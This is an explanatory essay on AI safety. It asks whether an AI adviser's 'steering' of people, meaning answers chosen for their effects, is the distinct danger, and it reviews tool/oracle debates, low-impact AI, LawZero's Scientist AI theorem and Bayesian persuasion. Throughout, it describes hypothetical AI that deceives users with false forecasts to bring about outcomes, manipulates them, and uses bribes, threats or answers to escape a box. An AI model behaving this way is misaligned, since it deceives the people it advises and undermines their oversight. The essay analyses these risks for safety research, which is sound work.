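# Steering versus mere causal influence: which effects of an AI's answers matter for safety

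## Two ways an answer can affect the world

An AI system that only answers questions still affects the world, because people read the answers and act on them. AI safety researchers disagree about which of these effects are worrying. Some hold that the distinctive danger is steering, which means giving an answer because of the effects it will have. On that view, an answer's other effects are like those of a weather report, in that they can be large without being a sign that the system is out of control. Others think unintended effects can also do great harm, particularly when millions of people consult the same system. The dispute matters in practice because several proposals for safe AI would remove a system's aims but leave its influence in place.

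Suppose a hurricane is two days from a coastal city, and the official in charge of emergencies asks an AI adviser whether to evacuate. The adviser recommends clearing the low-lying districts. She gives the order and, as anyone would expect, eighty thousand people leave their homes. The road inland jams for eleven hours, which nobody wanted but any traffic engineer could have predicted. Two strangers meet in an evacuation shelter and later marry. One of their great-grandchildren becomes a head of government and starts a war that would not otherwise have happened, and that nobody could have predicted from what was known on the day of the storm.

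### What the answer changed

The evacuation, the jam and the war are all effects of the adviser's answer, in a sense that goes back at least to David Hume in 1748 and that the philosopher David Lewis worked out in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis took a cause to be something that makes a difference "from what would have happened without it". Causal influence is therefore any difference an output makes to what happens afterwards, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

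To find the difference an answer makes, we hold the past fixed up to the moment of the reply, change the reply, and let events run on under the same laws of nature. The storm was already on its way when the adviser replied, so it would have torn the roofs off the two hundred houses even if the adviser had said "stay". The answer and the damage go together because the storm caused both. Because the past is held fixed, we can't reason backward that a reply of "stay" would have meant a mild forecast and therefore intact roofs, a kind of reasoning Lewis ruled out.

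Suppose the official's deputy had already drafted an evacuation order and would have sent it an hour later. The city would then have emptied even without the adviser, so by the simple test the evacuation did not depend on the answer, although the answer set it off. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Lewis dealt with it by tracing chains of dependence. The alert that reached people's phones at noon depended on the answer, and the evacuation depended on that alert, because by then the deputy had put her own draft away. To judge an adviser, though, we usually want to know how different things would have been without the answer. Here, the evacuation would have happened an hour later, and anything that followed from that hour would also have been different.

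An answer can also cause an effect without guaranteeing it. Lewis's later version requires only that the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. Those two strangers were very unlikely to end up on adjacent beds even with the whole coast on the move, but it would have been far less likely if everyone had stayed at home.

Lewis later counted absences as causes too, such as a gardener's failure to water the plants. An adviser that declines to answer therefore has causal influence, since the official will do something she would not have done with advice. Every event then has an enormous number of causes, a complaint that Peter Menzies named "the problem of profligate causation" and Baltimore (2011) discusses. Whether or not this is a defect in metaphysics, it means that nobody concerned with AI safety can sensibly require a system to have no causal influence, because every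 answer and every refusal has some. A workable standard has to single out certain effects.

### Steering and undirected influence

One way to distinguish steering from undirected influence is to ask why the system gave its answer. In steering, the effect helps explain the answer, either because the system gives that answer due to what its answers bring about, or because somebody keeps this system over another for that reason. Effects that played no part in why the system gave the answer are undirected influence.

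An undirected effect can still be systematic. An adviser that overestimates storm surges by half a metre because of a fault in its training data will push city after city towards needless evacuations, and after some years people on the coast may stop listening to warnings. These effects are undirected because nobody chose the fault to cause them, and the adviser does not overestimate in order to cause them.

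A single answer rarely reveals which kind of influence is at work. Say that six districts are going to flood, and that the official follows advice to the letter. An adviser that reports which districts will flood names six. An adviser that picks whatever answer will get the flooding districts emptied also names six. Now make the official a sceptic who clears only the first half of any list a computer gives her. The reporting adviser still names six, and three of them flood with people inside. The steering adviser names twelve, with the six that matter at the top. It has saved lives by saying something false. (Steering is not harmful by definition. Whether it does harm depends on what the system steers towards, and on whether the official would have consented to being handled in this way.)

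The test is to change how the world responds to the answer and see whether the answer changes too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), one of several attempts to define aims and intentions in causal models, bases its definition of agency on the same idea. It defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different consequences and they had some way of finding this out. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the test to separate "incidental influence" on some part of the world from a systematic attempt to influence it.

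Kenton and colleagues also noticed that the test can give different results for one device, depending on whether the process that created it is included. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves exactly as before, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say much the same of most systems produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it according to the results of its actions. The finished system is frozen and will not adapt, but retraining in a different environment would have produced a different one. This is why the definition of steering mentions keeping a system as well as giving an answer. An adviser might contain no forecast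 of its own effects and still give the answers it gives because somebody discarded all the versions whose answers had worse results.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

An effect is foreseeable if somebody with the information available beforehand could have predicted it with useful accuracy, whether or not anyone wanted it. The traffic jam is foreseeable even if the adviser has no model of roads and never considered traffic. Whether an effect is foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. Somebody could safely predict that some evacuees will make friends in the shelters, but not that two particular evacuees will marry. Better data and methods can also make more effects foreseeable.

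Foreseeability and steering are separate questions, and crossing them gives four combinations, all of which the storm can supply.

| | Foreseeable | Not foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| The effect helps explain the answer (steering) | The evacuation, if the adviser replied as it did in order to empty the districts | Officials respond faster to one version of the adviser, for reasons nobody could have guessed, and the vendor keeps that version because they do |
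| The effect played no part in the answer (undirected influence) | The traffic jam | The marriage, the great-grandchild and the war |

The same event can move to the other row without changing visibly. If the adviser only reported where the water would rise, and would have reported the same to an official who ignored it, then the evacuation belongs in the bottom row with the jam. The official did the steering, since she gave her order so that people would leave. The jam would move to the top row if the adviser's maker owned the petrol stations along the inland road and had tuned the adviser on their sales.

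The top right-hand cell covers answers selected for an effect that nobody could have predicted, which is possible when the selection happens after the effect. For example, a vendor might supply forty cities with slightly different versions of the adviser and, at the end of the season, keep the version whose cities lost the fewest people. That version happens to open every reply with the number of hours left, which makes officials act sooner. No one had evidence beforehand that it would, and the vendor may still not know that this is why the version did better. A case like this stays in the cell only briefly, because once the vendor has a season of records, the effect can be foreseen from them.

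Trying out versions and keeping the successful ones gives control only over effects that recur. That particular marriage happens once, so this process could hardly give control over it. The same is true of most effects far downstream of any answer, where small causes grow into large differences that no one could have predicted.

### Tools, oracles and agents

The hope of getting useful answers without steering is older than today's language models. It owes much of its prominence to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a post that explained why GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, would not recommend the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute argued that an AI far more intelligent than humans would pursue its goals so effectively that even slightly wrong goals would be catastrophic. Holden Karnofsky, then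 GiveWell's co-executive director, objected among other things that the institute had neglected a whole class of software.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore the result, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into driving a particular way. Karnofsky compared tools with agents by writing out a set of instructions for each. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a human, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives that scored well, while the agent carries out the action.

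In the storm, a tool would list the options (evacuate everyone, clear the low districts, shelter in place), give the expected deaths for each, and show the jam on the inland road. An agent would send the alert to people's phones. The tool searches over actions the official might take, ranked by what would happen if she took them, rather than over things it might say to her, ranked by what would happen if it said them. The distinction between steering and undirected influence depends on this difference, which shows up in cases like that of the sceptical official who halves every list.

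Karnofsky thought an advanced AI running as a tool would be "far more safe" than one running as an agent. He thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, since nearly all existing software could run that way. He was not highly confident, though, that intelligence can always be separated into scoring options and acting on them. He allowed that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to manipulate people deliberately. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the institute and read a draft, listed the tool argument among the complaints he considered mistaken but the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published replies that year.

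Karnofsky carefully distinguished his tool from an oracle, but the two terms still cause confusion. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition limits what the system can do but leaves open why it gives the answers it does. An oracle could be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, or it could have goals of its own that it can pursue only through its answers. Karnofsky complained that the institute's writers always pictured the second kind, an agent confined to a box.

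In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a perfect box, so the system can reach the world only through its answers. Their oracle maximises a reward, gets the highest reward for escaping, and always has at least one possible answer that would eventually lead to its release. They grant that this is pessimistic, but argue that a design that stays safe under the worst assumptions will stay safe under milder ones.

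More recent work treats agency as a matter of degree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides it into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. An oracle, which only answers questions, has a few affordances because its users act for it, so Bengio and colleagues accept that it may count as an agent acting indirectly. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, a highly intelligent predictor that will have no goals if the design works. The research organisation LawZero is now trying to build it.

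### Points of dispute

Everyone in this debate accepts that answers have effects. The broadest disagreement concerns the bottom row of the table. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's overview of its design, argues that a highly intelligent system with vast affordances and no goals would have no reason to use them in any particular direction. A footnote in the paper adds that rapid disturbances to a complex environment can be catastrophic even when each change looks minor, and mentions the influence of recommendation algorithms on public debate. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each of these points.

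People also disagree about where to draw the table's lines. If the adviser predicted the jam and recommended evacuation anyway, some would say it intended the jam and others that it merely accepted it. The columns are disputed too, because people differ on how much of individuals' and societies' behaviour a good enough predictor could foresee, and on how much control that foresight would bring. An adviser that knew exactly how the official responds to every possible wording might be able to get almost anything out of her, or it might still fail because she rings a colleague for a second opinion.

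Some forecasts help to make themselves true. If the adviser warns that the shops will run out of water, and the warning sends everyone to the shops, the forecast will have been right. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could in principle learn to prefer such warnings. Experiments can partly answer whether ordinary training produces such aims when nobody has asked for them. Who should be held responsible for the results is a legal question, which a court would face if, for example, a man died in the eleven-hour jam because no ambulance could reach him, and his family sued the company that made the adviser.

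## The case that only steering is a distinct danger

Every AI system has effects, so those who single out steering need a reason to set the other effects aside. They argue that effects nobody could foresee give no reason to prefer one answer to another, and that a complicated disaster is very unlikely unless something is aiming at it. LawZero has based a design for a safe AI, and a theorem about that design, on the second claim.

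### Judging impact on a coarse description

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, ran into the problem of universal influence while trying to define an AI that pursues a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and otherwise leaves the world alone. Their AI would maximise *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* measures success at the goal, *R* is a penalty for impact, and *μ* sets the penalty's weight. To measure *R*, they compare the world in which a signal sent down a wire switches the AI on with the world in which the signal fails. These worlds differ almost everywhere, because switching on the AI moves a few particles and the differences grow until eventually even the weather is different. Measured particle by particle, any AI therefore has an enormous impact, whatever it does.

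In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because it serves apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to count this as high impact, since any small thing could have changed the result of an election that close. They want to count only the changes that somebody could have predicted from knowing that the AI was on.

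Their remedy is to describe the world coarsely. The designers choose millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Two worlds that agree on all the measurements count as the same world. *R* is the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any set of readings. The breakfast adds almost nothing to *R*, because nobody can tell beforehand which way apricots will push the voter. An AI that covered the Earth in paperclip factories would predictably change many readings, so *R* would be large. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI's inability to predict chaotic processes helps separate small inadvertent impacts from large deliberate ones.

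This doesn't quite isolate steering, as the storm adviser shows. The war three generations later drops out of the calculation, but the evacuation and the traffic jam stay in because both were predictable. An adviser penalised for them would score best by saying nothing useful. Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that even the news that the AI had done something might affect economic policy or the development of AI, so there may be no value of *μ* at which the AI is both useful and safe. The penalty could leave out the content of the AI's message, but they warn that the message itself can then still be very dangerous. If a system influences the world only through its messages, that change exempts all the effects in dispute. Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023) reviewed these proposals and still called low impact "elusive" to formalise.

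### Effects that nobody could foresee

Leaving the war out of the calculation needs justification, since the war was far worse than the storm. The usual justification is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad. "Evacuate" might lead to the birth of a warmonger, but "stay" might lead to the birth of a different one, and nobody has any evidence about which is more likely. The possibilities then cancel in expectation, so the choice depends only on the foreseeable effects.

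In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman used such effects to object to judging acts by their consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler. Most consequences of most acts are hidden in this way, so Lenman argued that we have almost no idea which acts turn out best overall. He rejected the reply that the hidden effects cancel out, because he thought that having no idea which of two outcomes is likelier doesn't justify treating them as equally likely.

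In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves defended the reply for simple cases. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road eventually causes a disaster, there is an equally good story in which not helping her does. But she objected to the reply in cases where the uncertainty isn't symmetric, such as giving money for mosquito nets. This saves children's lives, and it also affects the size of future populations. There are reasons to think this will be good in the long run and different reasons to think it will be bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

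The adviser has effects of both kinds. The marriage in the shelter is a simple case. But if officials consult an AI in every emergency for twenty years, they may get worse at judging storms or they may learn from it, and there could be evidence for either. It is reasonable to assume equal odds for the war, but much less so for the slow effects of widespread use. An answer that is as likely to cause a war as to prevent one may still cause one, so it isn't harmless just because its effects cancel in expectation. But with equal odds, neither the official nor the adviser could have used the war as a reason to choose one answer over another.

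### Complicated harms are rare targets

Foreseeable harms need a different argument. Suppose somebody could disable a city's flood defences only by getting particular answers to 40 yes/no questions, asked by different engineers over several months. The engineers might ask whether a pump is due for inspection, or whether a valve can stay open overnight. If even one answer differed from the required sequence, someone would notice. An adviser that answered by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of producing the whole sequence, or about one in a trillion. Ten more questions would make this about a thousand times less likely. If the sequence did occur, it would be hard to believe that nothing had aimed at it.

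LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning. It accepts that intention is hard to establish, but claims that intention has a recognisable statistical signature, because it reliably produces an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never reach. Reliably finding something so rare takes some signal of getting closer. The paper argues that if training gives no such signal, training shouldn't find it.

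Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, where the harm is severe damage to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Suppose this harm requires the predictor to pass 100 harmful replies to each user as safe, and that one predictor in a hundred makes any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. Their theorem doesn't need independence, but this calculation does, so it fails when a single fault causes many of the errors. It also doesn't apply to harms that need only one mistake, such as a wrong dose.

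### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero wants its Scientist AI to have high intelligence but few affordances and no goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues call these the three pillars of agency, and expect that removing any one of them would substantially reduce the danger. A highly intelligent system with strong goals but no available actions could not affect the world. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its designers artificially gave one class double weight.

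Ordinary language models can pick up goals from their training text, because people write to persuade, sell and flatter, and a model that continues their text imitates them. LawZero's answer is contextualisation, which rewrites most claims in the data as records that somebody made them. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true. The predictor treats "the Earth is flat" as a separate statement and has to infer its probability from all the records together. If flat-Earth pages flooded the internet, the predictor would mostly learn more about flat-Earthers. Because all its training data must have this form, the predictor starts from random settings instead of from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for contextualisation but do not give a finished algorithm.

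The predictor is meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible causal explanations of the world that favours simpler ones, and updates it on a fixed set of records. A second component proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the predictor scores them. Fornasiere and colleagues allow this component to be misleading or even self-serving, because nothing it proposes counts until the predictor has scored it.

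The scaffold, LawZero's name for the ordinary code around the predictor, controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and it withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. The complete system therefore takes account of consequences, but through rules that people have written and can audit. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, but accept that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis. The hurricane is one such case, because withholding advice may leave eighty thousand people in their homes.

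### Consequence-invariance

The central requirement is that training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens after its answers go out. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, because training corrects it when it forecasts them wrongly. The rule also covers the choice between finished versions, so the vendor who kept whichever adviser's cities had lost the fewest people would break it, even if each version's own training had followed the rule. If LawZero later observes what a deployed answer led to, it may add the observation to the records for a new training run, like any other fact.

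Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition of consequence invariance, based on symmetry. They consider every way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. Training that favoured a predictor for bringing about one future instead of another equally probable one would fail this test, because swapping the two futures would change which predictor it favoured.

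They illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a probability between a quarter and three quarters that the number will go up, it goes up with that probability. Every announcement in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor constrained only by accuracy would be free to influence which way the number moves. To bring the number to +5 from everywhere, the predictor would have to give "up" a probability above one half at 4. But swapping up and down is one of the allowed relabellings, so a consequence-invariant predictor that favours "up" at 4 must favour "down" equally at −4, which pushes the number away from +5. It therefore can't bring the number to +5 from everywhere.

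The predictor could still steer toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues note this and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many mirror-image futures a harm has, which they don't analyse. The mirror image of +5 is obvious, but it is much harder to say what mirrors a flooded city, or whether anything does. The formal definition may therefore protect less against real harms than the example suggests. The example also concerns a predictor that is itself invariant, while LawZero requires only the training process to be invariant, since a half-trained network will make lopsided errors. LawZero says even this is difficult to certify from a system's outward behaviour.

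### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, and the theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance of this. The designers first choose a harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, with the scaffold's checks in place, raises the odds of that harm by more than a chosen factor compared with never answering. The next step is to sort all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, the training score that measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Then, at every stage of training:

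**chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell**

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. Their product limits the dangerous share in each band after training, so it also limits the average over bands. If R_shell were one in a trillion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. If training could instead multiply it by a trillion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

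Their argument that R_shell is small is a geometric version of the coin flips. Suppose that a predictor answers a million questions and that the harm turns on 40 of them. If its errors pointed in random directions, those 40 questions would account on average for 0.004% of its total squared error. The chance that they accounted for half of it would be less than one in 10⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But errors needn't point in random directions, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the errors that enable the harm can be much less rare if the loss is barely sensitive to them, since a band then has plenty of room for them. They therefore require training to give real weight to questions about harm, so that mistakes on those questions noticeably raise the loss.

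R_shell is even harder to measure. The low-loss bands matter most, but a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so nobody could estimate the share of dangerous predictors in those bands just by drawing random networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching within narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

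The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariance. If no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, training can favour them only by accident, when a property it does select for happens to correlate with being dangerous. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C_bad rather than deriving one. One worry is that the networks that learn best may contain an inner optimiser, a process that pursues its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimiser would still have to produce the same coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. This reply helps only if R_shell is small and training doesn't favour inner optimisers strongly enough to overcome their rarity.

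For readers who doubt the limit on C_bad, they offer a weaker result. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same checks. This result does not cover the intermediate stages. Neither result shows that the ideal posterior is safe enough. Many answers that each raise the odds of harm slightly might together raise them a great deal, so the designers have to check the whole deployment as well as each release. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so an answer that brings about a hazard can count as safe if the records contain no sign of that hazard.

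Bengio and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, or agentic scaffolds, meaning code that uses the predictor to choose and carry out actions. The paper therefore supports treating steering as a separate problem with its own remedy, but it doesn't suggest that a system free of steering would be safe.

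### The classifier that plays chess

Critics of the 2025 Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues have attacked its contrast between a chess engine and a classifier. A classifier trained to grade chess moves by quality has no goals by LawZero's definition. But if a person plays its top-graded move every turn, the classifier becomes a strong chess player, even though the only change is that people now treat its outputs as moves. If that is enough to turn a non-agent into an agent, the critics say, the distinction is too fragile to base safety on. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises a related worry with higher stakes, that a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer might list steps that include building an agent to do it.

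The best reply is that the classifier's grades don't depend on what anyone does with them. Suppose the person at the board plays the second-best move every time. A system that was trying to win through this person would start putting the best move second. The classifier would go on putting it first, and the person would lose games that a different ranking would have won. So although the classifier and the person together steer the game, the classifier doesn't steer the person. This matters for safety because people can correct for a system that doesn't adapt to them. An official who finds that her adviser overestimates storm surges by half a metre can subtract half a metre. But if the adviser was exaggerating to get her to evacuate, and could predict the subtraction, it would add another half-metre.

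The reply depends on where the grades came from. A classifier that learned from a fixed archive of old games could satisfy consequence-invariance. If the makers instead played a classifier's top-graded moves against opponents and kept the versions that won, they trained it on outcomes, and it may have learned to exploit those opponents.

The critics are still right about the combined system of classifier and person. If people run whatever code a system writes without reading it, any flaw in how the system judges good code directly affects the world. Bengio and colleagues accept that a complete system can be agentic even when the predictor at its centre isn't. They want any goals to be in the scaffold, where people can inspect them, but they leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to later work.

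## Whether skill at modelling people turns advice into control

Some writers on AI risk think that an adviser good enough at predicting how people will respond to its answers could bring about almost anything it aimed at, just by answering questions. Others think that no adviser could do much better than a skilled human, because events are too hard to predict and people are too attached to their own interests.

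### Choosing explanations by their effects

Karnofsky's tool works out the best action and reports it to the user. Yudkowsky (2012) argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that reporting the action is harder than it sounds. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of move sequences. If a far more capable system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers will soon want recommendations that users can understand. The system then has to predict what a user will believe after reading each possible explanation, and use those predictions to choose one.

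Which answer the system picks depends on how its designers score the result. If they score the accuracy of what it tells the user, it may pick forecasts that come true because the user heard them. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers score only how good the outcome is, the system may say something false to bring about a good one, like the storm adviser that named twelve districts to a sceptical official. If they score the user's happiness, it may talk him into taking drugs. Yudkowsky thought that "just make suggestions" was too vague to build and that attempts to make it precise would keep running into problems like these, though he did not claim that any one of them was certain.

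Karnofsky answered in the comments that a fixed procedure could print the plan and answer questions about it without having any goal of its own. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible but would be hard, because every plan has a huge number of effects and a report has to leave most of them out. A plan to free up computer storage might sound excellent if the report omitted that the plan would delete everyone's music. The system needs some model of what people care about to select that effect for the report.

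This is a good argument that a useful adviser needs at least part of a recipient model, meaning an ability to predict how people will respond to its answers. It gives less reason to think the adviser must steer, because a system could learn from old records that people value their music, and mention it for that reason, without adjusting the report to get a particular reaction from this user.

*Thinking inside the box* considers the worse case, in which the oracle already has goals. Such an oracle might pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, make threats, or give answers that slowly change the world until somebody releases it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

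An adviser can also gain influence because people stop checking its advice. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mainly argues that agents will outcompete tools, but it also describes how human oversight declines. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play together, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern thinks drivers who follow a route planner similarly become its "appendages". He adds that Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, is doubtless tested on its users to increase usage, which would give it a hidden objective. But drivers' obedience doesn't by itself show that anything is steering them, since the planner might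 recommend the same roads to people who ignored it.

### Persuading a judge with an honest test

An adviser can steer people without lying to them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and she convicts if the evidence raises this to at least 50%. She updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, but he must report the result in full, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

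Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no test, and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants if the test is perfect. The prosecutor does better with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. She convicts 60 people even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

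No test can do better than this. A test can raise the judge's belief for some defendants and lower it for others, but the average has to stay at 30%. If she convicts a share *p* of defendants, and believes each of them at least 50% likely to be guilty, then 0.5*p* can't exceed 0.3, so *p* can't exceed 0.6. The prosecutor reaches that limit by leaving her belief at 50% when she convicts and at zero when she acquits. Kamenica and Gentzkow get the same answer by graphing the prosecutor's chance of a conviction against the judge's belief. That chance jumps from 0 to 1 when her belief reaches 50%. If a test splits her belief between two values, his average chance of a conviction lies on the straight line between the corresponding points on the graph. The best line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), and its height at 30% is 0.6.

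This test doesn't make the judge right any more often. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right about the 70 innocent people. With it, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent people, which is also 70, whereas a perfect test would have made her right about everyone.

### What the prosecutor has to know

Suppose the judge requires 60% instead. When the prosecutor's test flags somebody, she is still only 50% sure that person is guilty, so she convicts nobody. If he had known her threshold, he would have chosen a test that flagged all 30 guilty defendants but only 20 innocent ones. Then 60% of the flagged defendants would be guilty, and she would convict all 50. In general, the largest share of defendants he can get convicted is her starting belief divided by her threshold, which here is 0.3/0.6, or half.

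| Convictions per 100 defendants | Judge convicts at 50% | Judge convicts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 30 |
| Test designed for a 50% threshold | 60 | 0 |
| Test designed for a 60% threshold | 50 | 50 |

If the prosecutor overestimates the judge's threshold, he loses ten convictions, but if he underestimates it, he loses all of them. He should therefore choose the cautious test unless he is more than five-sixths sure that her threshold is 50%. Matthew Robertson found something similar for judges who especially dread convicting the innocent. The prosecutor can gain even when this dread is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it.

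To get 60 convictions, the prosecutor needs freedom to choose among answers, an accurate model of the judge, and an objective. If the law required a perfect test, he would have no choice to make and would get 30. With a wrong model of the judge, he might get none. And if he wanted correct verdicts instead of convictions, he would choose the perfect test himself, even though he knew how to get 60 convictions. LawZero's design tries to remove the objective while leaving a predictor free to learn how people respond.

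An accurate model of the recipient may be hard to get. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how likely guilt is before any evidence, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge's threshold is 50%, the likelihood of guilt could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. It would be 20% if every convicted defendant had been just over the threshold and every acquitted one certainly innocent, and 70% if every convicted defendant had been certainly guilty and every acquitted one just under the threshold. A cautious prosecutor could design his test for 20%, which means flagging only a quarter of innocent defendants. If the true figure were 30%, he would then get about 47 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60. So he can still steer the judge with a rough model, but less effectively.

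A second opinion may not protect the judge if the prosecutor can plan for it. Suppose her clerk runs an independent check that clears half of all innocent defendants and never clears a guilty one. If the prosecutor knows about the check, he can choose a test that flags 60 innocent people instead of 30. The clerk clears 30 of them, and the judge still convicts 60 people. The check reduces convictions only if it clears more than four in seven innocent defendants. If it clears 80% of them, the prosecutor can get at most 44 convictions. The official in the storm who rings a colleague is in a similar position. If the adviser can predict what the colleague will say, it can adjust its advice to allow for the call, unless the colleague is very well informed.

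### How far persuasion can go

The same arithmetic limits what an adviser can achieve. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that opening a dam is right, and she would need to be 95% sure before opening it. The adviser can get her to open the dam only about 1% of the time, however cleverly it chooses what to tell her. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who is free to lie can't exceed this limit either, as long as the recipient is rational and understands how the sender chooses what to say, because she will discount what he tells her.

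The model therefore doesn't show that an adviser could get anything it wanted from a rational official. It could do that only if she reasoned badly or misunderstood its purpose. People make both mistakes, so the disagreement is largely about how much an adviser could gain from those mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like superhuman agents. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the forecasters work in teams with simple software.

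Their reason is that few real-world tasks expose human limitations as badly as chess does. Everything that matters in a chess game is on the board, and a human player loses to a computer because she can't search enough positions. Much of what will decide an election either hasn't happened yet or isn't in anyone's records, so searching faster helps less. If good forecasters are already close to the best anyone could do, a more intelligent system can't do much better.

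Narayanan and Kapoor complain that persuasion tests often ask people only to change an opinion or give a small bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. These tests are weak evidence of whether a system could get somebody to do something dangerous. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where they also published the essay, added that people change their behaviour once they work out what is getting in their way. A persuader therefore has to keep updating its model of them.

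These are good reasons to doubt that an adviser could talk anyone into anything, but an adviser might not need to. An official who evacuates a city because of a false forecast believes she is acting in everyone's interest. A system no more persuasive than a good human salesman could also talk to millions of people at once. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result extends directly to many recipients if each cares only about her own decision and the sender's gains add up. The total effect can then be very large even if the adviser can achieve only a limited amount in each conversation.

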